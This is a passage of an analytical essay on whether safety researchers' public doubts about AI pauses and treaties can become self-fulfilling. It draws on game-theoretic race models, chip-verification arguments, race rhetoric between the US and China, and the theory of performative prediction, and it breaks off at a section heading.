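# Self-fulfilling pessimism about AI treaties and pauses, and how expert statements change which policies are considered

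## The charge against doubtful researchers and the terms it uses

Since 2023, campaigners have been asking governments for a pause in AI, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable systems, by one company, one country or many. By 2026, people were also calling the slowdown "pacing", the word used in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, would welcome a pause but do not expect one. When they say so in public, they voice a feasibility doubt, which is a statement that a treaty or pause is unlikely to be agreed, or unlikely to work if it is. This is different from calling a pause undesirable. Some campaigners answer that such doubts help prevent an agreement.

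In her June 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore describes encountering such doubts when she began organising PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause. The idea had just polled well, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt. She asked the AI safety experts around her in Berkeley what they thought of it, and they told her that a pause was nearly impossible, technically and politically. They granted that the public might see the danger, but said that the issue did not matter enough to voters, that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement, and that politicians would avoid it. They also said that technical progress could not be stopped.

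Her essay then lists what had changed barely three years later. Americans, she writes, now rank the danger of AI as more important than abortion or guns. Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, had that week called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". The White House had just used export controls in a way that effectively shut off all access to Claude Fable, the most advanced model of the AI company Anthropic. A former White House adviser on AI, who a year earlier had wanted to "let the private sector cook", had shared an article with the caption "Yes" that argued development should stop at once if the companies' own warnings are true.

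This is one advocate's recollection, in an essay meant to rally supporters. Elmore names none of the Berkeley experts and quotes none of them at length, and the theme of her essay is that people misremember what they used to think, though she believes she does so less than most. Her phrase for the export controls, "partial pause", overstates their effect, because cutting off access to a finished model does not halt work on the next one. None of the four changes she lists is a treaty, and she says herself that a treaty is a long way off. If her facts are right, the experts misjudged how soon the subject would become respectable, but their forecast about an international agreement is still unresolved.

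According to Elmore, the Overton window moved. The term usually means the set of policies that a politician can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme, but Elmore uses it more broadly, for the ideas a society finds thinkable. The narrower sense is more useful for treaties, because a majority of voters can favour a policy that no senator will yet propose.

### Three claims inside one accusation

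People who blame the doubters usually treat three separate claims as one: the causal claim that doubts about feasibility lower the chance of an agreement, the factual claim that those doubts are mistaken, and the moral claim that people who want a pause hide that wish by talking about feasibility. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a researcher can be honest and correct about a treaty's poor prospects and still make them worse by saying so, and a researcher who is badly wrong can have no effect on anyone.

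The causal claim rests on an idea from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the account true. His example was a bank run. A rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors, and those who believe it rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the rumour comes true.

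On that definition, the prophecy has to start out false. In the wider sense, a self-fulfilling forecast is any prediction that comes true partly because people believed it and acted on it, even if it was reasonable from the start. For example, experts' dismissal of a treaty might halve its chances, from one in five to one in ten, even though failure was always the most likely outcome. The wider sense fits the AI dispute better, since hardly anyone on either side thinks a treaty was very likely to succeed until researchers spoke up.

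Merton's depositors can cause a bank to fail by withdrawing their money, but a safety researcher in Berkeley does not sign treaties, so the causal claim needs some path from the researcher's remark to the people who do. One candidate is the elite signal, a public statement by experts, executives or officials from which others infer what is true or respectable. A senator who hears that even the people most frightened of AI consider a pause hopeless may keep quiet, either because she concludes that it is hopeless or because she thinks she would look foolish proposing it.

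Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling between rivals. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, argues in a 2026 essay that two countries racing to build AI may each prefer to hold back as long as the other does. (Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, built simple models of such races in 2022.) But if each side assumes that the other will race, both race, and both assumptions turn out correct. Carlsmith explicitly says that prophecies about such a situation can be self-fulfilling.

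In MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, from September 2026, a journalist reports hearing from everyone that if their own company pauses, others will not, and it will fall behind. This is good evidence that the belief is common but no evidence that researchers caused it, since people in the industry could have picked it up by watching their competitors. Testing the causal claim requires looking at how forecasts alter behaviour in general, and at what happened after experts spoke in the nuclear test-ban debates, in the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s and in AI policy from 2023 on.

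Elmore's story counts against the strongest form of the claim. If the experts around her were nearly all doubtful, and opinion moved as far in three years as she says, their doubts did not hold it back much. She could reply that it would have moved faster without them, and a list of changes can't show whether that is true. The remarks she recalls were made in conversation with an organiser. They are not yet a signal to the Senate, though they may discourage a campaigner or steer volunteers and donors elsewhere.

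The factual claim depends on different evidence, much of it technical. One question is whether the parties to a pause could check that the others were complying, which arms-control specialists call verification. The test-ban debates are relevant here because scientists argued for years about what inspectors and instruments could detect. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out technical measures that could allow governments to coordinate a halt. Their paper does not show that governments will adopt these measures, but it does weaken the flat statement that a pause is technically impossible. Feasibility may also change with time, so a doubt that is wrong one year can be right a few years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines events and technical developments that could leave governments less able to restrain AI later,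 even if they wanted to.

Dishonesty is the hardest of the three to show. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an attack on the movement to slow AI, asserts that most of that coalition finds a forced halt to research "desirable but impractical to achieve". Even if that is accurate, a person who states both halves of the position is not being dishonest. The problem arises when someone tells a legislator that a pause is impractical and leaves out that he would like one.

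*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) offers softer evidence from inside the field. Grace had noticed that people worried about extinction tended to dismiss the idea of slowing AI, and she suspected that some of their motives were less admirable than their stated arguments: some hoped to live to see the benefits of advanced AI, while others disliked being on the side of the Luddites or found building minds too interesting to oppose. Many AI developers were also friends of the safety researchers, and campaigning against a friend's project is unpleasant. Grace agreed that the subject had been something like a taboo.

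These motives suggest that people came to believe what suited them, which is a failing but not lying. Grace also cautions that she was seeing only one part of a large community. Better evidence would compare what the same people say in private and in public, or show what they say once an open letter has made it safe to speak.

### What the doubters say

The doubts should be judged on their merits, because if they are plainly right, the dispute over who caused what matters much less. Grace quotes an early statement by Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected an attempt to slow research through regulation to fail because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would do harm by teaching AI researchers to see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. His doubt about feasibility and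 his objection that the attempt would do harm need separate answers.

Grace answers the doubt by arguing that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. She writes that the American drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone in any country pursues human cloning, and as far as she knows, this required no explicit agreement between countries. This evidence counts against the idea that nobody ever restrains research that cures diseases, but it is less persuasive against a doubter who is thinking about China, since few governments have feared that a rival's vaccines or clones would give it military dominance.

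Carlsmith, who wants restraint to succeed, gives the fullest list of barriers in his essay. He is fairly pessimistic even about regulation within a single country, but he rates its chances above those of an international agreement because a government can outlaw dangerous work and enforce the law, while no authority can do this between countries. The United States and China would each have to worry that the other was cheating in secret or would withdraw once that became convenient, and some countries might never join. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said more bluntly that if companies in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to stop them. In September 2026, after Amodei and other executives had nonetheless called for a slower pace, President Trump replied that "Whoever wins AI, wins", and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing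 The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to arrange than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

Distrust matters more where cheating is hard to detect. Training a leading AI model now takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and a few companies control key steps in making those chips, so outsiders can count chips and inspect data centres. Research on algorithms, the methods that get more out of each chip, is much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over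 two years, after three to four halvings, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years.

The figures during a pause could be quite different. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if fewer people and fewer chips are working on it, but he notes that AI systems able to do the research themselves could speed it up. He also cites a bad precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years in spite of it. To be sure that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research on algorithms, inspectors would need surveillance powers that Carlsmith finds frightening in their own right.

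Some leaders do not believe in the danger at all, and better inspections do not remove this barrier. A government that considers loss of control over AI a fantasy has no reason to hold back when its rival does, and may not want a mutual slowdown even if it could be sure of one. The pessimism of safety researchers is irrelevant to its decision.

Countries might also reach an agreement and regret it. A body strong enough to halt AI development everywhere might concentrate dangerous power in a few hands, especially if it also ran the one project allowed to continue. Democracies could give up a lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith sees a problem even with an agreement that let work resume once it was safe, because international inspectors would have to study the leading country's most secret methods to judge them, and that country would assume its rivals could see them too. A clumsy attempt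 might also provoke a backlash without improving safety. Most of these are reasons to think some pauses are undesirable rather than infeasible, though a government that expects to regret an agreement is less likely to sign it.

Despite his doubts, Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of committed countries could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, mainly by controlling chips and data centres. He is much less confident that it could do so for decades. He thinks the attempt is worth serious effort, and he warns that writing off cooperation between the United States and China could help prevent that cooperation.

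Amodei's proposals of September 2026 also treat feasibility as a matter of degree. *The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, reports that he thought the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, and harder still to get a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A legislator can use a ranking like that, but Elmore could not tell from the answer she remembers from Berkeley, "all but impossible", which kind of pause the experts had in mind or what would have to change before they thought it possible.

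## When expecting others to race makes racing the best choice

A government may race towards advanced AI because it expects its rival to race, or it may race whatever it expects the rival to do. An expert's gloomy forecast about the rival can change the government's decision only in the first case. Game theorists use two simple games to distinguish these cases.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, and by not cooperating otherwise. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who expects the others to leave to chase a hare does better to chase one himself.

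Grace models an ordinary arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to build weapons, and building costs one unit. A player with more weapons takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. So a player who builds alone gains nine and the other loses ten. If both build, each loses one unit, and if neither does, nobody gains or loses anything.

If the rival holds back, a player gains nine units by building and none by holding back. If the rival builds, the player loses one unit by building and ten by holding back. Building is better either way, so an expert who predicts that the rival will build gives the player no new reason to build. Both players end up worse off than if neither had built, but pessimism did not cause this outcome.

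That is true of a single round under fixed rules. Grace treats a real arms race as many rounds, and players who will meet again can answer restraint with restraint, so expectations do matter. Governments can also try to change the rules, for example with a treaty that punishes whoever builds. Pessimism can therefore do harm even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that considers such a treaty hopeless will not spend much effort negotiating one.

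### A race that might destroy the winner

Grace thinks AI differs from ordinary weapons because building it might ruin the builder along with everyone else. She therefore adds a chance, here called d, that both players lose all ten of their units if anyone builds. Otherwise, the outcome is the same as in the ordinary arms race. She calls this the "safety-or-suicide race" and sets d at 50%.

A lone builder now spends one unit and has an even chance of winning or losing ten, for an average of −1. A player who holds back while the rival builds loses ten units for certain, either in the catastrophe or to the rival. If both build, each spends one unit and has an even chance of losing ten, for an average of −6.

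| One player's average result when d is 50% | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Holding back is better if the rival holds back (a payoff of 0 rather than −1), but building is better if the rival builds (−6 rather than −10). Grace advises doing whatever the other player is doing. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt.

Real governments do not know what their rivals will do. Let q be the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. Grace does not calculate how high q must be for holding back to be the better choice, so the calculation below is this report's own, based on her payoffs.

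Holding back loses ten units whenever the rival builds, so its average result is −10(1 − q). Building brings 9 − 20d if the rival holds back, because the builder pays one unit, loses ten with probability d and wins ten otherwise. It brings −1 − 10d if the rival builds too. The average result of building is therefore q(9 − 20d) + (1 − q)(−1 − 10d). Holding back is at least as good when

q ≥ (9 − 10d) / (10d).

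If d is 50%, holding back makes sense only when q is at least 80%. A government that is 85% sure its rival will hold back expects to lose 1.5 units by holding back and 1.75 by building, so it holds back. If its confidence falls to 75%, it expects to lose 2.5 units by holding back and 2.25 by building, so it builds. Its choice changes even though the technology is no more dangerous and the rival's intentions may not have changed.

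The forecast comes true only if the rival builds too. Suppose each government starts out 85% confident that the other will hold back, and then experts in each country announce that the other country never will. Both governments' confidence drops to 75% and both build. Each then sees the other building and concludes that its experts were right. The same can happen if experts speak in only one country and the other government hears them. That government forms a new second-order belief (a belief about what others believe or will do). It thinks its rival no longer trusts it to hold back and will probably build, which is reason enough to build first. If everyone had believed a forecast of restraint instead, that forecast would also have come true.

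However, 80% is a high level of confidence to require. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets q at 50%, expects to lose five units by holding back and three and a half by building, so it builds. Doubters therefore can't solve the problem just by keeping quiet, because their silence gives a government no positive reason to expect restraint. In this game, silence would help only if the government already had such a reason and the doubters would otherwise have talked it out of believing it.

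The confidence a government needs depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks building is:

| Chance of ruin if anyone builds (d) | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | No confidence is enough |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 13% |
| Above 90% | None needed |

If the government puts the danger of racing below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Above 90%, holding back is always better because racing is close to suicide. Between those thresholds, holding back is better only if the government trusts the rival enough to do the same, and it needs less trust the more dangerous it thinks racing is.

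A pessimistic safety researcher may well raise a government's estimate of the danger while lowering its trust in its rival. Suppose that researchers testify and persuade a government that the chance of ruin is 70%, when it had thought 50%, and that its rival is only 40% likely to hold back, when it had thought 85%. The government used to need 80% confidence in its rival's restraint before it would hold back itself. It now needs 29%, so it still holds back. If the researchers had raised its estimate of the danger only to 60%, it would have needed 50% confidence and would have raced. Whether such testimony does harm depends on all of it, and a critic who counts only the remark about the treaty will misjudge its effect.

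These percentages are not real-world estimates. Grace says she made up the numbers, and that human extinction is obviously worse than ten times the cost of research. Her payoffs also make losing to the rival as bad as destruction. If destruction meant losing twenty units instead of ten, the confidence needed at a 50% risk would fall from 80% to 40%. But the only benefit of building AI in her game is the rival's property, so a government that expects new medicines and faster growth has more reason to build than she allows for.

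Grace also built a more complicated model, in which a country can be right to go slowly even when it is sure that its rival is racing. Each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and part of its safety work helps the other side. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. Putting everything into safety is still the best choice in the model, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and it is better for the rival to win with some safety than to win oneself with hardly any. Grace does not think much of these models, though she prefers them to the intuitions behind racing. The example assumes that the rival uses the safety research it receives. If China would do so, even certainty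 that it will race does not settle what the United States should do.

### Who gets there first

In Grace's simpler game, the danger is the same whoever builds the AI. Carlsmith drops this assumption because people who favour racing usually think their own side would be more careful. He imagines a government that expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and an eventual 10% chance if neither rushes.

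If its rival is going to rush, this government has two reasons to rush too, since finishing first would make extinction less likely and leave it in charge of whatever survives. But rushing when the rival holds back would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and control of the future may not be worth that added risk.

Whether holding back is the better response to a cautious rival depends on how bad a future led by that rival would be. Carlsmith puts no number on this, but the threshold can be calculated. If extinction scores 0 and a world led by one's own country scores 1, rushing against a cautious rival scores 0.5. Carlsmith supposes that if neither side rushes, the result is somewhere between a world led by one's own country and one led by the rival. If its value is exactly halfway between the two, holding back scores higher than rushing as long as a world led by the rival is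 worth more than a ninth of one led by one's own country.

Some officials might go below a ninth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could again accept a double-digit risk of disaster to avoid falling behind. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction is back in a prisoner's dilemma, even on Carlsmith's odds.

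Two rivals can also each believe they are the more careful one. At least one of them must be wrong, but each still has a reason to rush if the other does. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that Bob might sprint and would be less careful.

Carlsmith's remark about self-fulfilling prophecies applies here because neither side wants to change course alone, whether both are holding back or both are rushing. He adds that cooperation becomes more likely when a government can credibly show that it is willing to do its part. In some versions of his example, a second project would add its own danger to that of the first without enough benefit to make up for it. A government should then go slowly even when its rival is rushing, so expecting a race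 does not make racing the best choice.

His caveat about leaders who do not believe in the danger is more serious. In Grace's game, such a leader builds no matter what the other side does. A rival government that thinks ruin is 50% likely correctly expects this and builds too, because −6 is better than −10. The worried government's pessimism did not cause the other side to build, and only evidence about the danger, not a show of goodwill, could have changed that decision. So anyone who accuses a doubter of causing a race should first establish that the leaders on both sides fear what they are building.

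### When a pause would serve both sides

Grace's and Carlsmith's examples show what can happen under numbers they picked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out more systematically when a pause would be in a state's own interest. It responds to critics who call a moratorium on superintelligence infeasible because each state would gain by breaking it. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work.

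In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, both states face a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk if the pausing state wins, but it also makes that state less likely to win. The best choice depends on the capability gap between the states, how much better winning is than losing safely, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

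Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In "Safe Harmony", a catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause whatever the other does. In "Preemption", both race, though each may know that the race is likely to end badly. Racing is most tempting here when the two are nearly level. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses, while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it and races. "Trust" is the stag hunt, in which both prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will exploit it.

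The paper gives formulas for the boundaries of the stag hunt. The figures here apply them to two equally capable states when the winner takes everything, starting with the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty. At that level, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Once it is about nine times as bad, pausing is best even against a rival who races. Between those figures, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. At the higher level of uncertainty, the range shrinks to between about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

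Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning a technological contest is good. In this model, a government that agreed and accepted the 15% risk should pause whatever its rivals do. Governments that race anyway either do not believe in the risk or weigh it very differently, and mistrust of the rival is not the main obstacle to a pause in either case.

The result depends on a lenient definition of a pause. A state that pauses in this model can still win the race, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The choice is therefore between careful and hasty development, and careful development is easier to agree on than a ban. The model also has only two states, which move once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues list these as simplifications and expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. Their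 preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which followed its 2023 letter with a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues' evidence from the real world is less convincing than their model. They argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. None of this measures how the leaders of the United States and China weigh a catastrophe against winning the race. President Trump also rescinded the executive order soon after taking office in 2025 (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Roussel and colleagues themselves think that the room for a moratorium is still limited.

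### How talk of a race feeds expectations

Officials can seldom observe a rival's intentions, so they rely on what people say about them. For years, people have said that AI is a race. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the American national security think tank CNAS, opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". By 2019 that view was common in the world's capitals, and the essay warned that describing AI as an arms race was creating new risks.

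Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. The dangers they discuss include cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. But they thought the talk had some basis in fact. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Repeating an accurate report of a rival's ambitions both describes a race and encourages it, and it is hard to say how much it does of each.

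Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects political examples of the argument. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. In a submission to the White House that also complained about state regulation, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". American officials reject proposals for a global pause, saying that authoritarian competitors would ignore it, and China opposes any framework that might contain its progress. Abiri argues that each government is wary of binding limits because they might restrain it more than its rival.

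This pattern fits a failed stag hunt, but it would also appear if nobody's expectations mattered. A company that dislikes regulation has good reason to bring up China whether or not it expects China to race, and Abiri himself says the argument persists because it serves powerful interests. His evidence about China is weaker. Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI, which he connects with the race, but he admits that outsiders have to infer the government's motives from its public statements and successive drafts.

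He also questions whether a lead is worth much. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. But rivals this close are also most tempted to sprint, so the same figures can also support the argument that a pause would be harder to sustain.

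Rendall and colleagues come closest to describing a self-fulfilling forecast. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if the story of such a race takes hold. They say China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were racing, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that people associated with the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story. Even the American government has not consistently acted on it, having loosened controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

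There is evidence on the other side. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A country can want the best AI industry in the world without gambling on superintelligence, but an official in Washington who reads those two items may miss the distinction. Any prediction of what Beijing would do if it came to believe the American story is a guess. Rendall and colleagues' guess is reasonable, and they say only that it "may" happen.

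Visible racing doesn't prove that racing is wise. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) concedes that it sounds odd to deny that people are in a race when they say they are and act accordingly, but she argues that going fast may still be against their own interests. Some of them may also have different incentives from the public. In her article for Time, she wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most people, but matters a great deal to researchers and investors who hope for fame and money. She thought that calling AI an arms race strengthened the case for letting them pursue those interests.

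The speakers in these examples are mostly presidents, senators and company executives, so a safety researcher who doubts that China would keep to a treaty is telling officials something they have already heard from more powerful people. The remark could still do harm, because officials may take it more seriously from someone who would like a treaty. But nobody in this literature has separated the effect of the researchers from the effect of everyone else. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a group of British experts writing for a Cambridge University project warned that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. They may be right, but their warning does not measure that effect.

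One researcher on AI arms races tried to measure something close to this in a very small study of 42 members of an online chat group, whom the researcher considered well informed. About half, chosen at random, first read a story in which they were the president of the United States. China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China would give it control of the country's systems, including its weapons. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of the readers said they would authorise it. Both groups then estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways over the next hundred years.

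| Event in the next 100 years | Without the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a joint, monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four of these figures went up, though they should have gone down if frightening talk about a rival simply lowered trust. Perhaps the readers concluded that such an alarming crisis would alarm Beijing too, in which case a warning about the danger can also raise confidence in the rival. The two beliefs may therefore be less separate in people's minds than they are in Grace's game.

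These results are weak evidence. With only about twenty people in each group, a few unusual answers can shift an average by several points. The combined difference had a p-value of 0.040, so chance alone would produce one at least that large in about one in 25 such experiments. The same people answered all four questions, so the rises together are weaker evidence than they appear. The subjects were members of one chat group, not officials. The story also described a crisis but never claimed that cooperation was hopeless, so the experiment did not test the effect of doubting that a treaty is feasible. Testing that would require showing one group an expert's statement that a treaty will never work, then asking them whether they would still try to negotiate it.

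## How a public forecast can change its own outcome

Suppose a respected researcher privately gives an AI treaty a 10% chance and plans to say so publicly. If her estimate discourages officials, the chance may fall to 6%, making her published figure wrong. She could announce 6% instead, but that might discourage them further. Her public forecast will be accurate only if it is still right after everyone has heard it.

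Suppose an expert announces that the probability of a treaty is p, and let f(p) be the probability of a treaty once she has announced it. Her forecast is accurate if p = f(p), in which case p is called a fixed point of f. If nobody listens to her, f(p) is the same whatever she says, so she doesn't need to account for the effect of her own announcement.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves, as Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Two 1954 papers answered him. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied a market in which a published price forecast changes what suppliers expect, and so changes the price. Herbert Simon's paper studied election polls that sway voters. Both papers showed that an accurate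 public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast, as Palacio-Vera explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023).

Both papers relied on a theorem from topology, but a graph is enough for a single probability. The horizontal axis shows the probability the forecaster announces, and a curve shows the probability that results. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at 0%, because no probability is less than zero, and it can't be above the diagonal at 100%, because no probability is greater than that. An unbroken curve therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

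This proves that an accurate forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster has to know f, which means knowing how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera points out that she may never learn this. Grunberg and Modigliani still concluded that the main difficulty lay in private prediction, which means working out what would happen if the forecaster kept quiet. Jordan (1980), however, found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

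A forecast can also fail because people respond to it abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and the outbreak stays small. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the outbreak is large. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. Governments seldom respond so mechanically, and if the chance of distancing rose smoothly with the forecast, an accurate forecast would be possible.

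### Weak influence and tipping points

Two invented examples show how much the shape of f matters. In the first, researchers have a weak influence on the outcome:

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.2p

The only accurate forecast is 6.25%, since 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0625. Announcing 2% makes the chance of a treaty 5.4%, and announcing 20% makes it 9%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. That difference may matter if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe, but a treaty remains unlikely either way.

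The other invented example has a tipping point at 30%. If the announced probability is below that, the chance of a treaty is 5%, and otherwise it is 60%. Both 5% and 60% are accurate once announced, so a researcher can't choose between them on accuracy alone. If she says 5% and the talks fail, she can cite the failure as proof that she was right, but 60% would probably have looked right too if she had announced it instead.

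She might even prefer the lower figure because it would help her track record. Forecasters are often scored by squared error, which means the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a treaty as 1 and no treaty as 0. Forecasts of 5% and 60% would be equally accurate here, but the expected penalty is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.24 at 60%, because an event that could easily go either way is harder to predict. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore announce 5%, which would make the treaty unlikely.

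The same incentive appears in the weak-influence example, where it also makes her dishonest. Her expected penalty is about 0.059 if she announces the accurate 6.25%, but 0.05 if she announces 0%, even though she knows that the chance will then be 5%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is general. When a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the expert believes, and in the paper's simulations the error was often larger than 5–10%. Hardly any safety researchers are paid according to the squared error of their forecasts, but a person who wants a reputation for being right has a similar reason to predict failure.

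### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study the general problem under the name "performative prediction". Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues coined the term in *Performative Prediction* (2020), with mainly machine-learning models in mind. In their opening example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), covers both self-fulfilling predictions and predictions that make themselves inaccurate.

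Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards that are the same when predictions have no influence. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that appear after people act on it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would predict better when each is judged on the data that appear after people act on it. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a tenth of a point. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which is also how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which more than makes up for the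 error.

A forecaster can look for a stable prediction by announcing a number, seeing what happens and revising. In the weak-influence example, a first forecast of 20% produces a 9% chance. Announcing 9% produces 6.8%, announcing 6.8% produces about 6.4%, and further revisions approach 6.25%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges in this way if small changes in the model have only limited effects on the data and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. In the tipping-point example, the revisions also converge, but the result depends on the first announcement. Starting at 25% leads to 5%, while starting at 35% leads to 60%.

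Perdomo later showed that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however abruptly people respond, if the forecaster can randomise. In the Covid example, the forecaster could announce slightly more than 50% half the time and exactly 50% the rest. A large outbreak would follow half of the forecasts, so they would be right on average. But they would be nearly useless, since they would not help anyone tell the large outbreaks from the small ones. Perdomo warns that such predictions are often undesirable. Being right on average over many outbreaks also does not help someone forecasting a single treaty.

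Boeken and colleagues have a more practical remedy. In their example, the forecaster could say that there will be a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it. Both statements are true whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only by changing the decision named in the condition. A researcher could likewise estimate the chance of an agreement if both governments accept inspections, and the chance if they refuse. Her estimates could influence whether they accept without becoming false as a result. But if her estimates also changed how hard the two sides bargained after accepting inspections, they could again make themselves false.

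### Which case resembles an AI treaty

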